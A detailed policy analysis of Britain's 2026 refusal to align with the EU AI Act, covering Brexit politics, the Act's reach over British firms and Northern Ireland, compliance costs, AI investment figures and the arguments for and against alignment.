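Since the referendum, the EU has held that a country outside the single market cannot choose which parts of it to join. In 2017 its leaders ruled out British participation sector by sector. The EU has a practical reason for this position, since a British company that could sell AI products freely in the EU without meeting the AI Act would save money that its German competitors had to spend. Other countries, including member states, might then ask for the same terms.

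The EU still held this position nine years later. On the eve of the November summit, The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham will sign a Brexit reset deal tomorrow* (2026) described Brussels as "deeply wary" of letting Britain cherry-pick the benefits of membership. In June, The Irish Times (2026) had reported that Burnham would get no "free lunch", and that people close to the talks thought faster progress would require Britain to widen the reset.

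Partial access can also be expensive. According to the Centre for European Reform, the EU wanted Britain to help fund the EU's poorer regions in return for joining the European electricity market. Talks on Britain joining an EU defence procurement programme collapsed after the EU asked for about €6.5 billion in advance, close to a tenth of Britain's annual defence budget.

Critics reply that the EU makes exceptions when it wants to. The Centre for European Reform points out that the EU has been debating partial single market access for Ukraine and other candidate countries, and has sometimes treated Canada and South Korea more generously than Britain. It suspects a lingering wish to punish Britain for leaving. Switzerland has had selective access for decades, and the EU has now agreed to give Britain selective access on food and carbon. Even within the EEA, where free movement is the general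 rule, Liechtenstein may limit how many people settle there.

These exceptions make it plausible that Britain could add sectors and leave AI out. They are much weaker evidence that it could have free access for AI products while refusing the Act. Switzerland and Britain each accepted EU rules in the fields where they gained access, and Ukraine is adopting EU law in all fields because it hopes to join. The EU has been flexible about which fields an agreement covers, but much less so about the rules within them. Euronews took the November summit as a sign that negotiating one deal at a time was reaching its limits. If so, it would be harder for Britain to keep asking for exceptions.

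### What Burnham has said about rejoining

Burnham's support for rejoining the EU predates his time in office. In September 2025, as mayor of Greater Manchester, he said that in the long term "I want to rejoin" and that he hoped to see it in his lifetime (New Statesman, 2025). In May 2026, during a by-election campaign, he said there was a long-term case for rejoining but that he was not advocating it in that contest (Morningstar, *UK Labour party leadership rivals caught up in debate over EU ties*).

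As prime minister, Burnham went further for a few weeks. At Labour's conference in September 2026, he promised to set out the options for Britain's long-term relationship with the EU around the time of the November summit. He then told the BBC that Britain could stay as it was, consider a customs union, consider the single market, or "go all the way". *Burnham says rejoining EU among options for Britain* (Self, 2026) also reports that he repeated his wish for Britain to rejoin in his lifetime, but "not necessarily" for now.

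By 26 October Burnham was more cautious. He ruled out campaigning to rejoin the EU during the current Parliament and said, "I am not going to move ahead of the public" (EconoTimes, *Burnham Seeks Better UK-EU Deal, Rules Out Push to Rejoin This Parliament*, 2026). *Andy Burnham ‘not leaning either way’ on UK's future ties with EU* (Corbett and Lloyd, 2026) reported the same day that he did not favour any particular outcome, although he had earlier called for an honest discussion about restoring free movement.

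Burnham retreated further in the week before the summit. He told Welsh Labour that he would respect the party's manifesto red lines and the referendum result (Hughes, 2026, *Burnham Goes Cold on Rejoining the EU*). At the Lord Mayor's Banquet on 16 November, he said he would discuss the options with the EU after the summit and present them "to inform decisions in the next parliament". But in interviews the next day, he said he would set out options in December and that there was "no rush" (The European Union and the UK, 2026, *By dawn's early light*). These remarks are consistent if he plans to publish a list of options in December and leave the choice until after an election, but he has not clearly said so.

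The government's formal position was clearer. On 17 November the Cabinet Office's *UK-EU Summit package* (2026) confirmed that the red lines would stay for the rest of the Parliament. It ruled out rejoining the EU, the customs union or the single market, and a return to free movement. The summit did not change this. In his speech in Brussels, Burnham told EU leaders that they had delivered a "better deal" than the hard Brexit Britain had ended up with, but he proposed none of the closer relationships he had listed in September.

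### Where the refusal would stop being possible

As long as the government keeps to its red lines, it can keep refusing the AI Act with little difficulty. The red lines exclude both relationships that would bring in the whole Act, and a single market for goods would probably breach them too. An agreement on industrial products is the most likely source of trouble before the next election. If ministers negotiated dynamic alignment on medical devices or machinery, they would have to accept AI requirements for those products or persuade the EU to leave them out. If they accepted the requirements, Britain would be applying part of the Act, although ministers could still say it had not adopted it.

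After the election, how much of the Act Britain would have to adopt depends on which of Burnham's four September options it pursues. Keeping the current relationship would not conflict with Britain's refusal to align. Nor would a customs union that dealt only with tariffs, though one like Turkey's could bring in rules for AI in products. Joining the single market on Norway's terms would require the entire Act, as would full EU membership, so both are incompatible with the refusal unless the EU gave Britain a larger exemption than it has given Norway.

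Burnham can hope that Britain rejoins the EU in his lifetime and still refuse the Act for now. These positions would conflict once a government asked to enter the single market, well before Britain became an EU member. Ministers would then have to accept the Act or ask for an exemption, which the EU would not have to grant.

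## Which British companies must follow the AI Act anyway?

A British company must follow the EU AI Act if it sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, or if people there use its system's output. On 10 November 2026 the British government agreed to add the Act to the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland, so some companies that never sell to the EU will probably have to follow parts of it too.

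### How far the Act reaches

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* sets out who has to comply. A provider does if it places a system or model on the EU market, whether its office is in Munich or Leeds. So do providers and deployers outside the EU when somebody inside it uses their system's output. Without this rule, a Dutch bank could send its loan applications to a contractor in Britain, get back scores from software that did not meet the Act, and use them as if it had followed the law.

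The Act's preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU. On that reading, the Act would not cover a British consultancy merely because a client forwarded its AI-generated forecast to Paris without its knowledge. But the article itself omits the word, so a court may have to decide whether intent is required.

The Act applies to a British retailer that uses AI to rank CVs for jobs at its Dublin shop, because the retailer uses the output in the EU. It probably does not apply when the retailer ranks a French applicant for a job in London, because the recruiter uses the ranking in London, even though it affects someone in France.

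Most small British firms have no direct duties under the Act. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) argues that the Act mainly helps them, because model developers must now give information to businesses that build on their models. That is right for firms that integrate a model into their own systems, since developers owe them this information, but a firm that only uses a finished chatbot has a weaker claim to it.

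### Representatives and fines

A company outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative inside the EU before it sells a high-risk system there. The representative keeps the system's documents for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities. Non-EU developers of general-purpose models also need a representative, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk.

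A German authority can fine a company in Leeds, but collecting the money is harder. English courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and Britain has left the system under which EU countries collect one another's fines. The Act does not make the representative pay on the company's behalf. The authority could still pursue any money or property the company has in the EU.

The Dutch data protection authority faced this problem in 2024, when it fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no EU office, €30.5 million under data protection law. Clearview called the decision unenforceable, which it could do because it said it had no customers in the EU. A company with a German client has more to lose, since the authorities can order its product off the market and act against the client. Many British companies will probably first encounter the Act as a clause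 in a customer's contract.

### Leeds, Manchester and London

Suppose a company in Leeds sells the CV ranker to an employer in Stuttgart. In December 2026 it has little to do beyond obeying the bans and, if the product includes a chatbot, meeting the transparency duty. Once the high-risk duties start a year later, it must do everything a German competitor does and also appoint a representative. Those duties won't apply to a version already on sale by then unless its design changes significantly, but replacing the model that ranks candidates could easily count as such a change.

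British alignment would barely affect this company's German business. Britain would still be outside the EU, so the company would still need a representative unless Britain negotiated an exemption. But its sales to British employers would now fall under the same rules. This would cost the company fairly little if it already sold one version everywhere, and rivals that sell only in Britain would lose the advantage of cheaper paperwork.

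A Manchester company makes a triage tool that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first, and sells it only to hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. The Act does not apply to the company, though British medical device law probably does.

Alignment would change more for this company than for the other three. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the company would have to meet the high-risk duties for a product it had never exported. NHS hospitals, as public bodies, would have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The company would gain nothing unless it later sold abroad.

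Its position also depends on staying out of Northern Ireland. If it won a contract with a hospital in Belfast, its tool would have to meet the EU's medical device law, which applies there. And if a hospital in Newry transferred a patient across the border and doctors in Dundalk relied on the tool's score, they would be using its output in the EU.

A London developer that offers a general-purpose model to customers in France already has the most to do. It must meet the model duties and have a representative, and the AI Office can now fine it. Heaton reports that in late August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to several model developers, asking about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

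According to the Act's preamble, developers should respect EU copyright reservations wherever they train their models. The London company would therefore have to honour a French publisher's opt-out even if it trained its model in Britain. It can't easily put off doing so until it finds a French customer, because removing a book from a finished model is much harder than leaving it out of the training data.

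Stopping its advertising in France would not be enough either. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a developer can avoid responsibility for a customer's EU product by clearly forbidding anyone to use its model in the EU. A customer that ignores the ban and sells a product built on the model there counts as the model's provider, so a British start-up could take on a model developer's duties without having trained a model.

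Alignment would change the London company's technical work very little, because the company must already meet the AI Act's model rules to sell in France. The company might gain a second supervisor in Britain.

### How EU law reaches Northern Ireland

The fourth company makes machines in Belfast, where the question is more complicated. Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework lists the EU laws on goods that still apply in Northern Ireland to avoid a hard border with the Republic of Ireland. British authorities enforce these laws, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what they mean.

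EU law changes, and the Framework treats an amendment to a listed law quite differently from a new law:

| | Amends or replaces a listed law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the Framework | Article 13(3) and (3a) | Article 13(4) |
| If nobody acts | It applies | It does not apply |
| How that can change | Britain blocks it with the Stormont Brake | Britain and the EU agree to add it |
| Role of the Northern Ireland Assembly | 30 members from at least two parties ask for the brake | A vote with cross-community support, with exceptions |
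| Example | AI requirements for machinery | The AI Act |

The Stormont Brake is hard to use. The law must differ significantly from the one it amends or replaces and have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. The British government decides whether a request meets these tests, and must notify the EU within two months of the law's publication. If the government gives notice, the older version stays in force while the two sides discuss the new one.

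Ministers have taken the tests seriously, and their refusals have disappointed the brake's supporters. On 6 November 2026, 34 Assembly members asked the government to stop a reform of EU customs rules. Bryant refused twelve days later, saying in *Stormont Brake* (2026) that the request did not fully meet the criteria and that the reform would simplify customs for traders. His predecessor had refused the first request, about chemical labels, in January 2025. A House of Lords committee called the wider arrangements for giving local politicians a say "overwhelmingly complex" and "impossible" to navigate, according to Young, in *Democratic oversight measures for NI Brexit rules are ‘insufficient’, peers find*.

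### A saw made in Belfast

Suppose the Belfast company makes an industrial saw with a camera and software that stops the blade when it recognises a hand. The Digital Omnibus amended EU machinery law, and the Commission is now expected to add requirements similar to the AI Act's by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not need London's agreement to apply in Northern Ireland because EU machinery law was already on the Framework's list.

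The Cabinet Office (2026) explained in an August letter to an Assembly committee that the new requirements would cover a machine only if its AI is a safety component. The machine must also be of a kind that already needs an outside assessment, even if its maker can avoid one by following the relevant standards. The saw's hand detector is a safety component, but software that only measured how quickly the blade wears out would not be.

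The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) received no responses to its online survey, which was open from 6 to 16 August. The only reply to its consultation was an email from the Information Commissioner's Office. Machine makers may have been untroubled by the change, or they may not have replied because it was August and the detailed requirements did not yet exist. The committee concluded that the change met neither test for the brake.

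Using the brake would not have helped the saw maker much anyway. It needs a CE mark to sell in Northern Ireland, and the Cabinet Office expected outside assessors to be reluctant to help it get one if the machine did not meet the EU's AI requirements, even if those requirements did not strictly apply there.

For now, the company follows existing machinery law and waits for the Commission to write the AI requirements. British alignment would not change what the company has to do to its saws, but it would put competitors in Great Britain under the same rules, including those that never sell in Northern Ireland or the EU. Those competitors may face some similar rules even if Britain does not align, because the government told the committee it would consider AI requirements when it updates machinery rules for Great Britain.

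### The decision of 10 November

The saw maker would be in this position even if Britain had kept the AI Act itself out of Northern Ireland. In a July 2024 explanatory memorandum, the UK Government (2024) treated most of the Act as new law that would need its agreement. The exceptions were a few articles that amend older EU laws on vehicles, trains and ships' equipment. These only require lawmakers to take account of the Act when they write later rules. In its *UK Government Assessment of Impact*, the Department for Transport expected the article on ships' equipment to have "little - if any - practical effect".

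In March 2025, the Commission proposed adding the rest. It argued that the Act should apply in Northern Ireland so that goods could keep moving freely, according to MLex's *Would UK's AI approach be at risk*. Otherwise, a machine that did not meet the Act could legally enter Belfast and go on to Dublin without a border check. British ministers would not say whether they would agree. A spokesperson pointed out that the Act's main provisions could apply only with the government's consent, according to Irish Legal News' *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act*.

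British and EU officials finished discussing the Act's implications in May 2026, according to their *Joint statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026). The decision belonged to the Joint Committee, through which ministers and the Commission oversee the Brexit withdrawal treaty. The Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026) records that the committee adopted a decision on artificial intelligence that day. The Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) describes its effect as adding a newly adopted EU act to Annex 2.

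Britain did not have to agree. At the same meeting, the committee postponed a decision on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. But refusing permanently would have been risky because the Framework lets the EU take "appropriate remedial measures" if the two sides don't agree on what to do about a new law within a reasonable time. Ministers may also have wanted to avoid an argument about Northern Ireland going into the Brussels summit ten days later.

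The decision probably applies only part of the Act. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025) covered the Act's conditions and technical specifications for placing products on the market, and for putting them into service where this affects the free movement of products. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the proposal would apply the Act "to a limited extent", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

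If the final decision kept those limits, then once the product rules start in August 2028, a medical device or lift that contains high-risk AI will have to meet the Act before anyone sells it in Northern Ireland. The Act's rules on police use of facial recognition would not apply there, and its requirement that employers tell staff about a high-risk system probably would not either. The Act might cover a CV ranker sold to a Belfast employer, but it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts as a product.

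### Did Stormont have a say?

Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, ministers generally may not agree to add a new EU law unless the Assembly has voted for it with support from both unionists and nationalists. They can agree without a vote in exceptional circumstances, or if the law would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Unionists were unlikely to support adding the AI Act in the week when 34 members were trying to block a customs reform, so ministers probably relied on one of these exceptions.

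Critics who relied on there being no new border have a reasonable objection. Once the product rules start, a lift will need to meet the Act in Belfast but not in Liverpool. The government's best answer is probably the one it gave the Stormont committee about machinery, that companies supplying Northern Ireland mostly sell to the EU too and will follow its AI rules anyway. Even if that prediction is right, the legal difference between Northern Ireland and Great Britain will remain.

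Lawyer Barry Scannell called the Commission's proposal more symbolic than commercially necessary, since a Northern Irish company selling AI products in the EU had to comply with the Act anyway, according to Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*. Rory Campbell, also a lawyer, made a similar point in Lewis Silkin's *NI businesses may be impacted by both EU and UK AI laws* (2025) but warned that local companies might have to follow two sets of rules if Britain passed its own AI law.

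Both are right about exporters. But the decision could give companies that don't export to the EU duties they would not otherwise have had. Examples include a small manufacturer in Ballymena that sells only within the United Kingdom and a company in Birmingham that supplies Northern Ireland but not the EU.

Because the Act is on the list, future EU amendments to its product rules will apply in Northern Ireland automatically unless the government uses the Stormont Brake. Part of the Act now has legal force in one part of the United Kingdom, which has begun to align with it dynamically. This happened in the same month that the government told Bloomberg it had "no intention" of accommodating the Act. The two positions are compatible because the refusal concerned a new condition for closer relations, while the Northern Ireland decision carries out an existing treaty.

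### One product or two?

A company that must follow the Act in Germany can still sell a different version in Britain. The law scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' tendency to apply EU rules worldwide. This tendency is strongest when the EU market is too large to give up and separate versions are expensive.

The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, provides some of the best evidence. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites and found that they cut their connections to outside technology providers, such as advertising and tracking companies, even when the law did not bind them. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, which took them outside the new law.

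AI companies have sometimes withheld products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model for handling both images and text in the EU, though it still planned to offer it in Britain. Apple delayed most of its Apple Intelligence features for iPhones in the EU until 2025. Meta's main concern was data protection law and Apple's was competition rules, so neither case is direct evidence about the AI Act. Being outside the EU doesn't guarantee quicker access. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, users in both Britain and the EU had to wait until February 2025.

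There is little evidence yet on high-risk systems because those rules have not started. The Cabinet Office expects machine makers to adopt the EU's AI requirements as part of their normal business. This is plausible for a saw, since building two versions of a safety system would be expensive. The Leeds company could use the same CV-ranking software everywhere but register it, and report serious incidents, only in the EU. British applicants would then benefit from the bias testing but not the official oversight.

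### Who signed the code of practice

The clearest evidence on general-purpose models is the list of developers that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice. In August 2025 it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

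A developer that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. BDO's *EU AI Act – how it will work* says the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which met in January and March 2026. The code is separate from the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary pledges that Anthropic did not join.

The signatures matter to Britain because these companies usually offer the same models there as in the EU. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities, as the code requires, it does not need to repeat the tests for British customers, and anyone in Britain can read the public summary of the model's training data. But developers send reports of serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU, and Britain's AI Security Institute has no right to see them.

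## How strong are the arguments for and against alignment?

In March 2026, eight months before the government refused to accommodate the EU AI Act, the Treasury published a test for deciding when Britain should follow EU rules. The test allowed exceptions, and technology ministers soon pressed for AI to be one.

### The Reeves test

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the test in the Mais lecture, a speech on economic policy at a London business school. Reeves (2026), in *Mais Lecture 2026*, set three conditions for aligning with an EU rule:

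- Alignment should mean more growth, investment and jobs in the long term, and benefits for consumers.
- The EU's policy in the field should be stable enough, and compatible with Britain's own values and objectives.
- Alignment should preserve or improve Britain's security and resilience.

She accepted that Britain might need its own rules in fields that are unusual or strategically important, but said this "should be the exception, not the norm". The UK government's *Chancellor’s growth plan sets key principles for UK-EU alignment* calls the conditions "National Interest Principles". The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted how much had changed since Boris Johnson presented freedom from EU rules as the prize of Brexit.

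Reeves never said that AI was an exception, though it looked like an obvious one, since she called it "the defining technology of our era" in the same speech. Other ministers avoided the point too. Parallel Parliament's *UK Relations with EU* (2026) reproduces a written answer that Nick Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister, gave in June, five months before the refusal, to a question about what dynamic alignment would mean for AI and cryptocurrency. He openly claimed an exception for financial services, saying it was in Britain's interest to keep making its own rules for them. On AI, he said only that Britain faced similar challenges to the EU and was cooperating with it.

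### The dispute in Whitehall

The plan that leaked in April alarmed technology ministers because it was so broad. Chandler reported that it aimed at something close to a single market with the EU and would have let the government adopt EU laws without full parliamentary approval. A source told the *Financial Times* that Britain's "more laissez-faire approach is seen to have attracted investment". The source was describing a perception and did not say whether the approach had actually attracted the investment. The source also wanted opt-outs from EU rules but thought they would be hard to negotiate.

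Some of the ministers' fears went beyond the AI Act: annoying Washington, and having to favour European suppliers in public contracts. Chandler pointed out that a key EU proposal for favouring them left out AI, so the second fear may have been misplaced.

City AM reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said publicly that Britain's "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach gave it "a real edge" over Brussels. Andy Burnham abolished her department on 20 July and divided its work between two others, according to Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026). The department's view of the Act remained after it closed. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, became minister of state for AI with a place in the cabinet.

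### What compliance would cost

Nobody has yet measured the cost of the Act's high-risk rules, because they don't start until December 2027. The estimates people usually quote are forecasts from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

*UK-EU Alignment and Divergence* (Barnard, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) links to the best-known forecast, by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. In July 2021 the think tank predicted that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It took its main assumption from a study for the European Commission, which had found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system, and applied that percentage to all AI spending.

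The researchers objected that their 17% was for a company that had none of the required practices in place, and that the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If a tenth of systems are high-risk, the same method gives a fall in investment of about 2%. The Commission's own forecast in April 2021 was lower still for each product, at €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical €170,000 system compliant and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it.

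These averages understate the burden on small companies. The Commission's study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. That would be about a tenth to a sixth of annual sales for a start-up that makes a CV ranker and has a turnover of €2 million, but negligible for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. The Digital Omnibus has since simplified the paperwork for smaller firms, so their costs should now be lower.

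Compliance costs are therefore a good argument against imposing the high-risk rules on small British companies that sell only at home, but a weak argument about the AI industry as a whole, because most of the industry doesn't make high-risk systems.

Founders complain about regulation, but not just AI law. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Atomico, almost 70% of founders called Europe's regulatory environment too restrictive and 18% found it supportive, according to Startups Magazine. The barriers they named most often were fragmented markets, capital markets and labour law. Britain could not fix market fragmentation by staying outside the Act, and might make it slightly worse.

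### Did light rules attract the money?

Munchau makes the boldest version of the investment argument, warning that EU rules would make much of the recent investment in British AI companies worthless. He wrote that these companies had raised €12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than those in all EU countries combined.

His figure comes from the data company Dealroom, but the original is in dollars. UKTN's *Record AI investment drives strongest UK startup funding since 2022* (2026) gives it as $12.6 billion (roughly €11 billion at the time) and credits the analysis to Dealroom and HSBC Innovation Banking.

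The comparison with the EU is harder to trace. UKTN reports that Britain attracted 39% of European venture capital in those six months, but this covers companies of every kind. It implies that the rest of Europe raised about $27 billion. Munchau's claim would be true if less than 47% of that went to AI. This is plausible, since Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026) put AI's share of European venture capital in 2025 at over 30%, but the published figures don't prove it.

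Other counts of the same six months are lower. The data company Tracxn counted $9.6 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Artificial Intelligence Funding Rockets Higher* (2026). Startups Magazine's *UK tech sector valued at $1.6 trillion* (2026), published a few weeks before the half-year ended, reported more than $11 billion, also from Dealroom. Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026) gives a larger sum because it counts all technology companies and includes loans, such as €2.3 billion of debt for a data centre business.

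The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the most useful figures for longer comparisons between Britain and the EU because it applies one method to both. Its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* covers the latest full year, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the OECD's totals for 2012 to 2024.

| Source | What it counts | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
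| OECD data in MUFG | Venture capital for AI, 2012–2024 | $39bn | $73bn |
| OECD | Venture capital for AI, 2025 | $13.8bn | $15.8bn |
| Dealroom and HSBC, in UKTN | Venture capital for AI, first half of 2026 | $12.6bn | No matching figure |
| Tracxn, in Crowdfund Insider | Funding for AI companies, first half of 2026 | $9.6bn | No matching figure |
| Tech.eu | All technology funding, including debt, first half of 2026 | €18.7bn | Germany €6.3bn, France €6.0bn |

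Britain's lead in AI investment per head is much older than the Act, which entered into force only in August 2024. Between 2012 and 2024, British AI companies raised roughly three and a half times as much per head of population as those in the EU, which has about 450 million people to Britain's 69 million. Britain applied EU law for nine of those thirteen years, although much of the money arrived after 2020.

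Britain's lead over the EU grew in 2025, to nearly six times as much investment per head. That is what we would expect if the Act were to blame, but the OECD notes that three deals, worth $6.7 billion together, made up about half of Britain's total that year. Without them, Britain's figure per head would have been about three times the EU's, although it's a little unfair to remove the largest deals from Britain's total and not the EU's.

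The 2026 boom was even more concentrated. Five companies took 84% of the money Tracxn counted, while the number of funding rounds fell from 74 in the first half of 2025 to 69 (Greenberg, 2026). If light regulation had made Britain a better place to start an AI company, the number of rounds should have risen too.

The Act also seems unlikely to make much of this investment obsolete, given what the five companies do. Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs, Nscale and FluidStack supply computing power, Wayve develops self-driving technology, and Ineffable is a research lab. The Act puts few duties on drug discovery or on renting out chips, and leaves cars mostly to vehicle law. Ineffable looks the most likely of the five to face the rules on general-purpose models, once it has a model to offer.

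Several of these companies have roots in Britain's time as an EU member. Wayve started in Cambridge in 2017. Isomorphic grew out of Google DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, and a former DeepMind researcher founded Ineffable. Skilled people and earlier successes probably explain more of the boom than the government's choices about AI law.

Analysts and investors disagree about how much regulation holds the EU back. Richard Windsor, a technology analyst, told Chandler that a hostile approach to regulation was a large part of the reason the EU is behind. He cited the founder of the AI agent OpenClaw, who left for the United States as soon as the product became popular. This is weak evidence, because an ambitious founder might have gone to California whatever the law in Europe. Pärson (2026), a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone, wrote that the answer "isn't regulation" and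 blamed Europe's dependence on infrastructure that others own. The investor Prosus named a shortage of capital as well as "friction", which includes overlapping rules.

Ministers still have some reason to worry about what investors think. According to Rothschild & Co, 74% of the venture capital invested in Britain in 2025 came from abroad, the highest share in ten years. A foreign fund that knows little about the Act might see alignment as a sign that Britain had become less welcoming, even if the companies it backs would have few new duties.

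That effect could be real, but nobody has shown how large it is. It would also do little to change Britain's or the EU's position relative to the United States, whose companies raised $412.7 billion of venture capital across all industries in the first half of 2026 (Axios, 2026), about 24 times the British total.

### Taking rules without a vote

A stronger argument against alignment is that Britain would have to follow rules it can't vote on. The government has accepted this for food, so opponents of alignment need to explain why AI is different.

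One reason is that the AI Act settles political questions, such as when the police may scan faces in the street, while most food rules are more routine. Another is the size of Britain's industry, since a country risks more by letting someone else write the rules for a larger industry. Barnard and colleagues observe that British finance is large enough to compete with the EU's, which has encouraged governments of both parties to write their own rules for it. By the OECD's count, British AI companies raised 87% as much venture capital as those of the whole EU in 2025.

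In May, according to Westminster Brief, a Conservative MP asked Narayan in Parliament to rule out binding British technology companies to an EU framework. The MP said the framework worried technology leaders even in some member states.

Parliament currently has little control over AI policy, because neither the regulators' five principles nor the AI Security Institute has a basis in statute. Barnard and colleagues argue that control over law-making has gone mostly to ministers since Brexit, and note that the Commons no longer has a committee dedicated to EU matters. Refusing the Act therefore keeps decisions in Britain without giving MPs much more say in them. MPs could still write their own law and amend it later, which they could not do with an EU rule.

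### A law that keeps changing

When Reeves gave her lecture, the Act did not meet her condition about stability. Its main high-risk rules were due to start in August, and the EU had not agreed whether to postpone them. On 28 April negotiators talked for about twelve hours without reaching a deal, according to techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026). They disagreed mainly about AI in products that already had their own safety laws. A British minister who wanted to align that spring could not have told companies what they would have to do, or by when.

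Barnard and colleagues recall that the EU also had to rewrite much of the draft in 2023 because it had not foreseen the rise of generative AI, which produces text and images. They think both late changes show that Britain was right to wait.

By November the argument about timing was weaker, because the Omnibus had set new dates. The Act may change again, but someone who objects only to the timing should be willing to reconsider in 2028, when most of the rules will be in force. The delay supports waiting, but the government set no end date for its refusal.

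The Omnibus also made the Act somewhat less burdensome, partly meeting the demands of critics who said in the spring that the rules needed softening. This removes part of the case against adopting the Act.

### Two sets of rules

Supporters of alignment argue that different rules in Britain and the EU force exporters to do the same work twice. Barnard and colleagues argue that, for regulation generally, even a lighter British rule adds costs for a business that also has to follow the EU's.

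The duplication argument is weaker for AI than it sounds, because Britain has no separate AI law for exporters to follow. Alignment also would not excuse the Leeds company from its duties in Germany. Duplication would become a serious problem if Britain wrote its own detailed requirements for the same products, such as a different bias test. This concern is a good reason for Britain to use European technical standards where it can, but a much weaker reason to adopt the whole Act.

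Britain has less reason to align with the EU on AI than on data protection. The last Conservative government planned a bold reform of data protection, but politicians settled for smaller changes because Britain might otherwise have lost the EU's permission for data to flow freely, which would have affected companies at once. The EU has offered no similar benefit for aligning on AI.

The technology industry has not asked for the Act. Instead, techUK wants mutual recognition, which would save exporters money without putting new duties on companies that sell only in Britain.

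Businesses that buy AI have different interests from those that sell it. Polling in techUK's *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais lecture* found that 62% of businesses outside the technology sector had made adopting technologies such as AI a key priority. Under the Act, an employer that bought software to rank CVs would take on some duties but also get declared accuracy figures and a product tested for bias. Few small employers could demand these from a supplier by themselves.

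### Weaker protection for people in Britain

The EU AI Act bars a call centre in Cork from using software that judges its workers' moods from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. No British law bans such software outright, so a call centre in Cardiff might be able to use it, though it would need a lawful reason under data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office warned in 2022 that the technology was immature and could discriminate.

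Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to close this gap and several others. Its 20 recommendations include a ban on inferring people's emotions and a duty to check for harm, which would apply to both AI developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator or only a partial one. Its survey with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 found that 72% of people in Britain would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation.

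Barnard and colleagues think the EU may have overregulated AI, but they accept that it has given people greater protection. They also criticise British governments for justifying technology policy almost entirely by its benefits to business.

The difference between Britain and the EU will grow when the AI Act's high-risk rules start. Until then, rejected applicants can't use those rules in either place. If Britain has done nothing by 2028, the comparison will look much worse for the government.

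Protection is also a better argument for a British law than for alignment. Britain could adopt the Joint Committee's proposed ban or the Trades Union Congress's 2024 draft bill without copying the Act. The bill would create a right to human review of high-risk decisions at work and limit emotion recognition that harms workers. Alignment has a practical advantage over both proposals because the EU has already written the text.

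Some groups want more than the Act would give them. On 30 November 2026 Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors wrote to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, asking for "personality rights" that would let people object to AI replicas of themselves. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that Equity, the performers' union, organised the letter and says more than 5,000 of its members signed.

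The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" is exaggerated. A celebrity can sometimes sue over a false endorsement, and data protection law covers people's faces and voices. But no British law gives people a general right over their likeness, and the Act would not create one. It requires people to label deepfakes, which does little for an actor who objects to the replica being made at all.

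### Drift, and the case of copyright

Anand Menon, who directs the research group UK in a Changing Europe, wrote the day after Reeves's lecture that when the EU sets important rules, Britain can "align, diverge, or drift", and that it too often drifts.

AI policy provides plenty of evidence for his argument. In January 2026 Lewis Silkin reported that the government had carried out 38 of the 50 recommendations in its AI action plan, but only half of those on regulation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told MPs that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Less than three months later Jonathan Reynolds was arguing against a national law. Ministers can reply that the G20 agreement is now their plan. Waiting for it may be sensible, but companies still can't tell what rules they will face if the talks fail.

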